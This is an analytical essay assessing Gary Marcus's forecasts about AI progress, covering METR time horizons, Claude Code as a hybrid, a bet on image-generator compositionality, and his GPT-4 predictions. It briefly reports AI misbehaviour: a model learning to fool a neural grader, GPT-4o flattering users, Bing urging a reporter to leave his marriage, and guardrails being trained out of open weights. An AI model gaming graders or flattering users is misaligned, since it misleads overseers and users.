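METR's estimates began at two seconds for GPT-2. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed the estimate for GPT-5, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave those for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The newest estimates are from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

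| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 to 5 minutes |
| Best model at the time | March 2025 | about 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Best public models | November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

From the month Marcus's essay appeared to November 2026, the horizon grew about 2,700-fold, or one doubling every five months. The ratio is rough because METR changed its tasks along the way. Growth has also sped up. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues put it at 3.6 months, or about 110 days. If ability had been approaching a wall, the doubling time would have lengthened.

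The individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest, and Cotra gave a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR (2026) also corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered some recent results by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

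Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This means that time horizons overstate some of the progress between GPT-4 and early 2025. The objection doesn't apply to the growth since then, because those horizons are longer than the range in which difficulty barely changes.

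In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus replied to METR's first results that a graph can be intriguing without meaning very much. A 50% success rate is certainly a low bar for someone who wants dependable machines. At 80% success, GPT-5's horizon was only 25 minutes, but that was 150 times as long as the 10 seconds METR gave for GPT-3.5.

It is less clear how far these gains carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's series with what OpenAI and Google had reported about research work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon rose between June and October 2026, but much more slowly than the extrapolations implied.

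Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer, because reinforcement learning needs a reliable signal of success. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress on several measures of AI capability sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared, but warned that it may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR has since tested models on some of these tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

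Marcus wrote in Fortune in February 2025 that developers were all demonstrating reasoning models on mathematics and coding, where they could generate plenty of verified data, and that the method was unlikely to work as well in the open-ended world. He deserves credit for predicting that progress on open-ended tasks would lag, but there is no evidence yet that it has stopped. Kinniment and colleagues find improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

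METR also studied progress at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

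### Pure scaling and AGI

Marcus came to prefer the reading about AGI. In his 2025 review, he said a key claim of the essay was that adding data and computing power to existing language models would not produce AGI. Some people had believed the opposite. Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote in May 2022, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" But even he was not relying on size alone, since he listed smarter memory and innovative data among the things still to work on, which Marcus's quotation shortened to "etc".

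Pure scaling has not produced AGI, and the leading companies no longer rely on it. The claim therefore stands, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Developers turned to reinforcement learning because it improved their models more for the same money. That does not show what a purely pre-trained model would do with a million times more computing power, and nobody is likely to find out. Reinforcement learning also adds no symbols, so it was not what Marcus had prescribed. In his review he counted the need for "new techniques besides pure LLMs" as a success for the essay, which is fair, but most of the essay was about adding symbols in particular.

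The claim also had no date. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who founded Robust.AI with Marcus, made a similar claim in *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (2026). He pointed out that steam power transformed the world repeatedly for about two hundred years before it stopped being the best answer to new problems. He wrote that current machine-learning methods may run out in the same way, but nobody knows when. His only conclusion, a sensible one, was that researchers should already be working on successors.

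### Marcus's review of his own essay

Marcus thought in early 2025 that the essay had been "bang on" in most respects. He had good evidence that language models still made errors. OpenAI had just released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports with references. It had apparently made up figures in a much-praised paper on tariffs, and it mixed up which athletes had played for which teams and when.

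Marcus judged his own record on useful ability more generously. He admitted that the essay had not predicted one more giant leap followed by a stall, but said this had happened and was "broadly consistent" with his warnings. He did not count reasoning models as another leap because their gains were concentrated in areas such as coding and mathematics. The longest time horizon METR had measured for a model was then about an hour, and it has since grown more than twentyfold.

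He made one real concession, that the essay "didn't anticipate how well a system like Deep Research might work". This matters more than he suggested, because in 2022 he had complained that GPT-3 could not integrate information from basic web searches. Within three years, a language model was doing that in a commercial product, though with mistakes. He correctly predicted that the mistakes would persist but underestimated how useful the model could be despite them.

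### Claude Code and the case for hybrids

Marcus ended the 2022 essay with some optimism because he saw neurosymbolic AI gathering momentum. In his 2025 review he counted AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as one of its two successes. AlphaFold's second version had carefully designed ways of representing three-dimensional structure, but DeepMind removed much of that built-in geometry from the third version, in 2024, and its predictions improved.

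The other was R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. During R1's training, a program with fixed rules checked some of its answers, for instance by comparing them with known solutions, and rewarded the correct ones. DeepSeek preferred rules to a neural judge partly because a model can learn to fool one, which supports Marcus's view that symbols are dependable. But the rules only graded R1's answers during training, and the trained model answers questions without them.

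Marcus's main example became Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its language model proposes an action, such as reading a file or running a test, and ordinary code, called a harness, carries out the action and returns the result. This repeats until the job is done. Claude Code's source leaked in 2026. That April, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus described a central component of 3,167 lines, largely one big if-then conditional with 486 branch points. He called this "straight out of classical symbolic AI" and wrote that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. In May, Marcus (2026) called its success "complete vindication" for everything he had said since 2001.

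Claude Code is a hybrid by any broad definition, but such a definition may be too broad to be useful, because if-then rules are ordinary programming. One sympathetic reader commented under the April essay that OpenAI had screened GPT-3's output by simple text matching. If that makes a product neurosymbolic, then the GPT-3 that Marcus and Davis ridiculed in 2020 was part of a neurosymbolic product, and so is almost every publicly available language model.

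Marcus also offered no test of his explanation for why Claude Code works so well. A test would hold either the model or the harness constant and change the other. METR's series of horizon estimates is the closest available evidence. METR runs models in its own general-purpose harnesses, and the estimated horizon still more than doubled in the two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The estimates are noisy, but the long trend also points to better models as the main source of improvement. The tools are still necessary because a model needs them to run and test programs.

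In 2024 DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two systems that relied on symbolic methods. A year later, DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal standard with language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English, without a symbolic prover. Symbols turned out not to be necessary for finding difficult proofs, but they are still the best way to check them, and AI companies now use proof checkers to verify many of their mathematical results. In 2022 Marcus had named formal verification as an advantage of symbols.

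Andrew Lampinen, an AI researcher who trained as a cognitive psychologist, disagrees that such tools vindicate the symbolic side. He argues that networks that use outside symbol systems fulfil older ideas from connectionism, the tradition that explains thought by neural networks. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and two colleagues had suggested that people do long multiplication by writing symbols on paper and responding to what they see, so the brain needs only to recognise patterns. On this view, Claude Code is a neural network that uses symbolic tools much as a person uses pencil and paper. Hinton's 2015 comparison of symbols to the aether, which Marcus cites as proof of hostility, was also about what goes on inside a mind.

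Lampinen's reply is strong against Marcus's older theory that the network itself needs variables and rules, but weaker against his engineering advice. Marcus called deep learning "one tool among many" in 2018, and Marcus (2026) insisted that he had always wanted neurosymbolic tools to be "part of the solution". Someone who wanted useful software would have done well to follow that advice.

How much credit the hybrid forecast deserves therefore depends on how broadly it is read. The broadest version, that successful products would combine networks with conventional software, came true but was a safe prediction, since Marcus already described Google Search and AlphaGo as hybrids in 2022. A narrower version, specific enough to confirm, is that developers would hand arithmetic, program execution and proof checking to separate symbolic programs instead of waiting for larger networks to do them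 reliably. This also happened, and Marcus came close to predicting it in the essay, at a time when many people expected scale to be enough.

Marcus set out the most ambitious version in *The Next Decade in AI*, which also called for large stores of explicit knowledge, machinery for reasoning over them, and detailed models of the world. That version is specific enough to test, and no leading language-model product works that way. In April 2026, Marcus said that the first of his four parts had come about and that the other three would follow "in time".

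## A wager on whether image generators could follow a description, 2022 to 2025

In April 2022, a month after Marcus's essay about the wall, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a neural network that turns a written description into pictures. It could imitate almost any artistic style, but it often combined the parts of a description wrongly. Scott Alexander asked it for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right and a green table underneath. The pictures contained most of these shapes and colours, but in the wrong arrangement.

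The problem is compositionality, which means that the meaning of a sentence depends on its words and on how grammar combines them. "A brown dog and a black cat" contains the same words as "a black dog and a brown cat", so a system that registers only which words occur cannot tell them apart. To draw either one, an image generator has to put the right property on the right object. Marcus had not defined his wall in March, but that September he wrote in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?* (Marcus, 2022) that he had meant compositionality "more than anything else".

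### Fourteen prompts and a horse

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had access to DALL-E 2 and shared it with Marcus and Davis. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) tried fourteen descriptions they had designed to be hard and looked at ten images for each. Five of the descriptions had at least one image that was completely right, but none had all ten right.

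One description was of a donkey and an octopus holding opposite ends of a rope while a cat jumped over it. Every image contained a donkey, a cat, a rope and some creature with many legs, but none showed more than one of the relations correctly. When the three asked for an oil painting of a couple caught in heavy rain with no umbrellas, half the images included an umbrella.

Whether five out of fourteen is a good score depends on what the image generator is used for. Marcus and colleagues pointed out that an illustrator can generate ten pictures and keep the best, while a safety-critical system has to meet a much higher standard. Much of the later argument about the bet was over which standard to apply.

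In May Google announced a rival generator, Imagen, and advertised its "deep level of language understanding". Marcus replied in *Horse rides astronaut* that Imagen could draw an astronaut riding a horse, but that all four published attempts at a horse riding an astronaut had failed. Some opponents suggested that the model had sensibly learned that horses don't ride people. Then Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, got Imagen to draw the scene by rewording the request. Marcus concluded that Imagen could draw the scene but had not extracted from the plain sentence who was riding whom.

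Marcus thought the systems' design was the cause. They treat a phrase as a string of words, with no step that works out its grammatical structure, so he called it "wishful thinking" to expect them to be fully sensitive to that structure. In October, *DALL-E 2 Fails to Reliably Capture Common Syntactic Processes* (Leivada, Murphy and Marcus, 2022) extended the criticism to eight grammatical phenomena, including word order, passives and negation. The evidence supported Marcus's diagnosis of the 2022 models, but no one yet knew whether later models would need a separate grammatical step.

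### The terms of the bet

Alexander had run into the same trouble while using DALL-E 2 to design stained-glass windows. He wrote that a slightly better language model would probably solve most of it, perhaps within months. A commenter called Vitor disagreed, because he thought the failures showed such systems had no internal model of the world. "Truly solving this issue seems AI-complete to me," Vitor wrote. An AI-complete problem is one that only a machine with general intelligence could solve. Vitor offered to bet on it and invited suggestions for a test.

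In June 2022 they settled on five prompts:

1. In stained glass, a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth.
2. In oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat.
3. As digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail.
4. As a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick.
5. In pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

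On 1 June 2025 they would give these prompts to the best image generator of the day, which Alexander could choose, and make ten images for each. Alexander would win if, on at least three of the five prompts, at least one image had the scene "correct in every particular". The loser would pay $100. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement, according to *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten.

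Vitor had made a limit claim, and the bet replaced it with item claims about five sentences, which were much easier to refute. If a generator gets a given picture right with probability p, its chance of at least one success in ten tries is

1 − (1 − p)^10.

When p is one in fifteen, this comes to about 50%, and the chance of passing at least three of the five prompts is also about 50%. If the prompts were equally hard, a generator that got fourteen of every fifteen pictures wrong would have had about an even chance of winning the bet for Alexander.

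### The premature victory

Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, on Astral Codex Ten. A reader who worked at Google had run the prompts through two of the company's unreleased generators, Imagen and Parti. Alexander judged that Imagen passed three prompts and Parti two, while DALL-E 2 and the public model Stable Diffusion passed none. Imagen would not draw people, so Alexander had replaced the people in the prompts with robots. He saw "some evidence" that scaling and normal progress were enough to improve compositionality, but he didn't claim that Imagen had fully mastered it.

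Marcus objected that five questions were too few, that pupils don't get ten tries at each exam question, and that Alexander had tried several models and celebrated the best one. He compared the result to a short run of coin flips. The comparison is weak, because a generator is far less likely to put a top hat on a cat in a factory by luck than a coin is to land heads. The bet's terms also allowed Alexander to pick the best model. But Marcus was right about the ten tries, which let a very unreliable generator pass. He also pointed to a better test, Winoground, though it tests matching rather than drawing. A model has to match two captions made of the same words to two pictures. People scored about 90%, and none of the models did much better than chance.

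In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 242*, Alexander accepted that five examples could not justify much confidence. He denied that Google had used him, explaining that he had been "begging" for someone to run the prompts.

Alexander retracted the claim itself in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 245*, and listed it among his mistakes, because of how other people saw the pictures. Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings of AI output, had ten people judge the Imagen pictures, and only the cat clearly passed. The raters split evenly on whether the llama had a bell on its tail, and none thought the robot looked like a farmer. When the company asked people to guess the prompts from the pictures alone, none mentioned lipstick, a farmer or a cathedral, so Alexander may have seen some of these details only because he knew what to look for.

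### From DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT

Other optimists also expected success too soon. Forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) put the chance of a win that year at 90%, with Edwin Chen of Surge AI as the judge. In January 2024, Chen found in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that OpenAI's DALL-E 3 passed only two prompts and that its rival Midjourney failed on all fifty of its pictures.

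| Prompt | Imagen, 2022, judged by Alexander | Imagen, 2022, judged by Surge AI's raters | DALL-E 3, January 2024 | ChatGPT, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven with key | Wrong | Wrong | 0 of 10 right | Right |
| Cat in top hat | Right | Right | 9 of 10 right | Right |
| Llama with bell | Right | Split | 0 of 10 right | Right |
| Fox in lipstick | Wrong | Wrong | 0 of 10 right | Right |
| Farmer with basketball | Right | Wrong | 2 of 10 right | Right |

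DALL-E 3 got eleven pictures out of fifty right, well above one in fifteen, but nine of the eleven showed the cat. Google's Imagen 3 became the next leading model in late 2024. A LessWrong post, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, scored it at four out of five. Alexander gave it three, which would have been enough to win, but he could not reach Chen for a ruling and let the bet continue.

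On 1 June 2025 the image generator in ChatGPT, part of OpenAI's GPT-4o, drew all five scenes correctly. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, accepting that the basketball was red apart from the picture's yellow tint. Alexander announced the result on Astral Codex Ten in July and reported that each picture had come out right on the first try, which was far better than the terms required. Five successes in five tries imply a success rate of at least 0.05^(1/5), or about 55%, at the 95% confidence level.

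### How much the win proves

Like DALL-E 2, ChatGPT's generator is a neural network that learned from examples to connect words with pictures, and it has no separate step for building the grammatical trees that Marcus thought were missing. Better models of the same broad kind corrected these failures. This doesn't show that size alone corrected them, as the full title of *My Bet* had suggested it would, because DALL-E 2 was a specialised image system, whereas OpenAI built the new generator into a general-purpose language model. Alexander's original guess, that the improvement would come mostly from a better language model, fits what happened more closely.

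In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded that Alexander had won but called it "a stupid bet", because developers can train a model on any public prompt. Such training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Marcus reported in the same reply that ChatGPT had correctly drawn a new scene, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten changed the details of two examples that Marcus had used in 2022, and got a correct stack of coloured blocks and a horse riding a cowboy. Models can also fail on well-known prompts. In *Image generation*, Marcus tried his horse and astronaut example on Google's Imagen 4 in June 2025, after it had been famous for three years, and the model failed all four times.

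Marcus had a better argument against the broader claim Alexander later drew from the bet. In 2022 Alexander had written on Astral Codex Ten that he expected the next update to fix "certain particular minor problems", not all of them. In 2025 he described the same wager as a bet that AI would "master image compositionality". His own post contained a counterexample, in which ChatGPT could not get everything right when he asked for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a specified headline, while a raven on its shoulder held a key. Marcus asked for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and ChatGPT failed four times in a row.

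Marcus said he had found half a dozen such failures in less than an hour, and predicted that they would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He did not say how much searching would count as easy.

### Longer descriptions

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, measured how quickly accuracy falls as descriptions get longer. Human judges accepted 96.7% of the pictures that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image made for an older benchmark. Its prompts described one or two kinds of object and used numbers no higher than four. The new prompts had between three and ten components, counting each object, property, number and relation. One of the longest described seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants. The best of eight models got 35.8% of the new prompts entirely right.

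A low score on long prompts doesn't prove that combining the parts is what goes wrong. A model that gets each component right 90% of the time, independently of the others, will get ten right together only 0.9^10, or 35%, of the time. Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, separate the two problems with a ratio:

ρ = (success rate on the combined prompt) / (product of the success rates on its parts).

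If ρ is 1, separate errors simply add up, and more reliable parts would solve the problem. If ρ is below 1, the parts interfere with one another, which is closer to what Marcus calls a failure of compositionality. Vatsa and colleagues report interference and conclude that simple scaling cannot remove it, but the study they cite for the interference dates from 2023 and does not cover the generator that won the bet.

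Image generators still have difficulty with large numbers of objects. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy dropped sharply as the requested number rose, and that all nine systems and methods it tested were weak above 50 objects.

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, October 2026) tested newer generators on 801 prompts written to be as hard as possible, such as 23 dice that add up to 131. The best image generator met every requirement on 23.9% of the prompts. Many of them also call for arithmetic or physics, so the result doesn't show how often generators fail on ordinary descriptions.

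Hu and colleagues also compared ways of helping a generator. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9% alone and 33.0% when a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the prompts first. When GPT-5.6 Sol instead wrote a program that drew the picture, it scored 37.5%, so rewriting prompts was enough to achieve most of the gain. On spatial and three-dimensional reasoning, however, rewriting lowered the score from 18.4% to 12.5%, while the programs scored 28.2%. The comparison is imperfect, partly because the language model had internet access when it wrote programs, but it supports the critics' view that exact arrangement requires symbolic tools.

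These scores don't settle whether a generator understands what it draws. Vitor had argued that following such descriptions requires an internal model of the world. Either ChatGPT's generator learned enough of such a model in training to draw the five scenes, or he was wrong and the failures of 2022 were poor evidence that a world model was missing. Alexander thinks understanding is sufficiently deep pattern matching, while Marcus replies that many different mechanisms can produce the same picture. Researchers would have to examine what happens inside the network to decide between them.

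## GPT-4: seven forecasts before release and the reading afterwards

On Christmas Day 2022, while the image wager was still running, Marcus published seven much broader forecasts about GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. He had not used the model, but he knew several people who had, and all of them were impressed. He guaranteed that "minds will be blown". Based on rumours that GPT-4 had essentially the same architecture as GPT-3, he expected it to lack internal models of the world. He thought that after the initial excitement, closer inspection would show that many of the old problems remained.

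### The forecasts and how they fared

GPT-4 is long obsolete, so a verdict for late 2026 has to be mainly about its successors. This is fair to Marcus because he extended the forecasts himself, writing in *Review of past predictions* (Marcus, 2025) that they had "largely held true" for every model released in 2024, with only the seventh still pending.

| Forecast | March 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
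| 1. GPT-4 will make many stupid errors that are hard to predict | Right | Right, but errors are rarer |
| 2. Its physical, psychological and mathematical reasoning will be unreliable, and so will its medical advice | Right | Wrong on textbook mathematics, partly right on the rest |
| 3. It will often hallucinate, its guardrails will be too weak or too strong, and bad actors will eventually replicate much of it | Right, but too early to judge replication | Mostly right |
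| 4. Programmers will not be able to connect its output reliably to other software | Right | Mostly wrong |
| 5. It will not be AGI by itself | Right | Right about GPT-4, hard to apply to models with tools |
| 6. Alignment, or making AI do what people want, will remain unsolved | Right | Right |
| 7. AGI will need built-in knowledge and explicit reasoning tools, and within a decade the field will turn from pure scaling to combining methods | Too early to judge | Right about the turn, open on AGI |

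Evidence for the first and sixth forecasts appeared before the launch. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and urged him to end his marriage. Microsoft later confirmed that the chatbot had been running on GPT-4. Alignment problems have continued. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. Models also still make puzzling errors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports that they struggle with tasks that people find trivial.

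How often a model hallucinates now depends partly on how developers train it to handle uncertainty. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that its o4-mini answered 75% of a set of hard factual questions wrongly. A small version of GPT-5 got only 26% wrong, mostly because it declined to answer about half of them. As for replication, Meta published the parameters of Llama 3.1, which performed about as well as GPT-4, in July 2024. Anyone who has a model's parameters can train its guardrails away.

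The fifth forecast gave three examples of what GPT-4 would not do "without external aids": beat Meta's Cicero at the board game Diplomacy, drive a car reliably, or make a robot as versatile as the housekeeper in *The Jetsons*. Nobody has shown GPT-4 doing any of these. But developers now routinely supply their models with search, code and other tools, so the condition excludes the way most people use them. The seventh forecast was that the field would turn away from pure scaling within ten years, and it did so in about two. Marcus also expected a turn to built-in knowledge, which has not happened.

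### Marcus's reading after release

In March 2023, Marcus wrote, "GPT-4 is amazing, and GPT-4 is a failure." He praised its scores on standardised tests such as the LSAT, its ability to process images, and its quick adoption in commercial products. But he thought it had solved none of the core problems of truthfulness and reliability he had described in his essay on deep learning hitting a wall, and he noted that OpenAI's section on GPT-4's limitations read like a repeat of that essay. He also pointed out that Bing still hallucinated even with access to current search results.

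Marcus called GPT-4 better than its predecessors quantitatively but not qualitatively. He did not say what a qualitative improvement would look like, so it's hard to see what result could have changed his mind. His second forecast included a more specific claim, that GPT-4 would solve many individual items from earlier tests. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) soon confirmed this by retesting old prompts.

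Marcus's best complaint was about OpenAI's secrecy, which he called a step backwards for science. OpenAI said that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the same broad type of network as GPT-3, but did not disclose its size, its training data or how much computing power was used to train it. Outsiders therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from scaling, which was the main point in dispute.

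### Connecting a model to other software

Marcus's fourth forecast was that nobody would be able to connect GPT-4 simply and directly to a database or virtual assistant "with predictable results", and that developers would not be able to translate users' words into their intentions reliably enough. A conventional program needs its input in an exact form. A flight-booking program, for example, might require an airport code and a date such as 2023-05-04, and it will fail if a language model sends "Boston, early May" instead. The forecast covered both this kind of failure and correctly formatted requests for the wrong flight.

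OpenAI announced plug-ins for GPT-4 nine days after its release. That summer, Davis and Aaronson tested two of them in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (2023). Wolfram Alpha is a symbolic mathematics program with large databases of facts. Code Interpreter lets GPT-4 write and run Python programs. Davis was a critic of language models and Aaronson was on leave at OpenAI, so they had no shared interest in a particular result.

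Davis and Aaronson wrote 105 problems before they began testing. Davis's 32 "Arbitrary Numerical" problems combined fairly elementary science with awkward calculation, such as finding the angle between Sirius and the Sun as seen from Vega. His 53 "Calculation-Free" problems offered a fixed set of answers. One asked whether two people who each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan can live 100 miles apart. They can, because the lake is so large, but GPT-4 said no with either plug-in. Aaronson's 20 "Motivated Numerical" problems were questions somebody might ask out of curiosity. The last column of the table comes from *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (Davis, 2024), in which Davis repeated the test on OpenAI's first reasoning model.

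| Problems | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary Numerical (32) | 8.25 | 10 | 24 |
| Calculation-Free (53) | 30.7 | 34.2 | 48 |
| Motivated Numerical (20) | 14.3 | 13.8 | 18 |
| All (105) | 53.3 | 58.0 | 90 |

GPT-4 did only moderately better on the Calculation-Free problems than random guessing, which would have scored about 22.6. Eight of these problems were about what an astronaut on the moon would see during an eclipse. GPT-4 got two right with Wolfram Alpha and three with Code Interpreter. Davis and Aaronson compared its overall performance to that of a middling undergraduate, but warned that the absolute scores were meaningless because the choice of problems was arbitrary. They also believed the plug-ins had helped a great deal, though they ran few tests without them.

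Many of the errors arose in the exchange between GPT-4 and Wolfram Alpha. GPT-4 called Wolfram Alpha 40 times for the date of the Hundred Years' War and then stopped, although it could supply the date without help. On another problem, Wolfram Alpha returned the exact answer as a fraction with more than 1,500 digits in the numerator and denominator, and GPT-4 did not send a query for a decimal. GPT-4 also miscalculated compound interest when it did not call Code Interpreter. Marcus was therefore right about GPT-4 as it stood in the summer of 2023.

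OpenAI had already begun to fix the format problem in June 2023, when it introduced function calling. The programmer describes each available function and the information it needs, the model replies with a function's name and that information in a standard format, and the programmer's software runs the function and returns the result. OpenAI later reported that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 followed complex formats less than 40% of the time. By August 2024, training had raised this to 93% in a newer model, and OpenAI reached 100% on the same test by adding a conventional program that, at each step, blocks any continuation that would break the format. The last seven percentage points therefore came from explicit rules of the kind Marcus recommends, although they made this part of his forecast false.

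Choosing the right request is harder, and no rule about format can guarantee it. OpenAI trained its models o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, to decide when and how to use tools. A coding agent such as Claude Code depends on long chains of these decisions. If a job needs 100 requests and each succeeds 99% of the time, all 100 will succeed only 37% of the time (0.99^100). Agents do better than this because the other software reports errors and the model can try again. Models now finish long software tasks in METR's tests, which they could not do without operating other programs.

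This makes the fourth forecast mostly wrong for current models, although an agent can still carry out a valid command that the user didn't want. Marcus's own assessment of it in 2025 was too generous, since the format problem had a solution by August 2024. His later praise of Claude Code is also hard to reconcile with the forecast, because Claude Code is a language model connected to other software. Claude Code fits his seventh forecast, that the field would combine language models with other techniques, much better than his fourth.

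### Mathematics and space

The rise from 58 to 90 on the 105 problems came from o1-preview, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length, and not from better tools, since it had no plug-ins. The score of 90 may be slightly too high. Davis described errors on two problems that he did not count as wrong, and he ran only three of twelve similar questions about whether a series of cities goes clockwise, assuming that the model would get the rest right. The problems had also been online for a year, though he doubted that this mattered much.

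One problem that supports him is to work out when a satellite will next cross the plane that contains the circle of latitude 40 degrees north. The plane is parallel to the equator, so a high satellite crosses it at a different point from where it passes directly above that latitude. GPT-4 and o1-preview both missed this distinction. In *A set of 20 handcrafted problems*, Davis (2025) tried the problem on o3, o4-mini, and o4-mini with web search, nearly two years after it was published, and all three made the same mistake.

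They did much better on the set as a whole. The best of the three, o4-mini with web search, scored about 83%. Davis, who called himself a "notorious AI-skeptic", concluded that it would now be laborious to collect many problems of this kind that the model got wrong. Most of the errors were ones a person might make, which counts against the first forecast as well as the second.

Most of o1-preview's errors had involved spatial reasoning. By 2026 several models scored around 90% on Snap's 80-question test, *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs*, though it may be easier than Davis's problems. In June 2026, Scientific American reported that at least one model had answered six or seven of ten research-level mathematics problems essentially correctly. The models also produced "copious amounts of garbage" that people had to sift out. They have since solved much harder problems. "Unreliable" can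 therefore still describe a model's typical output on hard mathematics, but it is no longer a good guide to what the model can do.

Marcus's forecast about medical advice is harder to judge. He predicted that GPT-4 would "occasionally" produce dangerous nonsense and would not be trustworthy enough to advise patients. The first part is true of any model that ever gives dangerous advice, and the second depends on an acceptable error rate, which he did not specify.

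### Why "still" is easy to win, and a bet that Alexander declined

The first six forecasts are all that some weakness will persist, and none includes an estimate of how often it will appear. More than a million people signed up for ChatGPT within two weeks, so even if errors were very rare, users would find plenty of absurd answers to post online. A forecast that such errors will "still" happen comes true even if the model has become a hundred times more reliable.

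Such a forecast also does little to separate rival theories, because a result favours one theory over another only to the extent that the first made it more probable. If Marcus was 99% sure that GPT-4 would make stupid errors and an optimist was 95% sure, the errors raise the odds on Marcus's view by only about 4% (0.99/0.95 ≈ 1.04).

Alexander was an optimist of this sort. He declined the one-day bet Marcus offered him in June 2022 because he agreed that Marcus and Davis would find many reasoning failures in GPT-4. OpenAI's secrecy would also have made it impossible to check the bet's condition about GPT-4's architecture.

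Marcus and Alexander disagreed mainly about what the failures proved. Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3, and he asked whether the child lacked a model of the world. He also made his own forecasts, giving a 97% chance that before 2030 there would be a language model that Marcus admitted was significantly better. That forecast was as safe as any of Marcus's, and Marcus called GPT-4 "clearly better" nine months later. Alexander gave only a 66% chance that by the same date a model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning and could, for example, beat a ten-year-old. This forecast is more useful because Marcus's theory implies that a language model without added structure should fail such a test.

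Marcus's forecasts were more informative as a reply to people who expected GPT-4 to be close to AGI. He correctly said in advance that those people were wrong. The fourth forecast was the boldest of the first six, because many developers were already trying to build products that would prove it wrong.

### Chomsky's essay in The New York Times

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) published *The False Promise of ChatGPT* six days before GPT-4's release, and made a stronger claim than Marcus had. They wrote that language models had "ineradicable defects" because the models find patterns in data, whereas people look for explanations.

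One of their examples was the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that other people can't reason with John. They thought a program might well take it to mean that John refuses to talk to anyone. The same day, a user quoted in MetaFilter's *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023) asked ChatGPT, which answered that John's stubbornness made him difficult to communicate with. This was a single run, but the essay had not reported any for this sentence.

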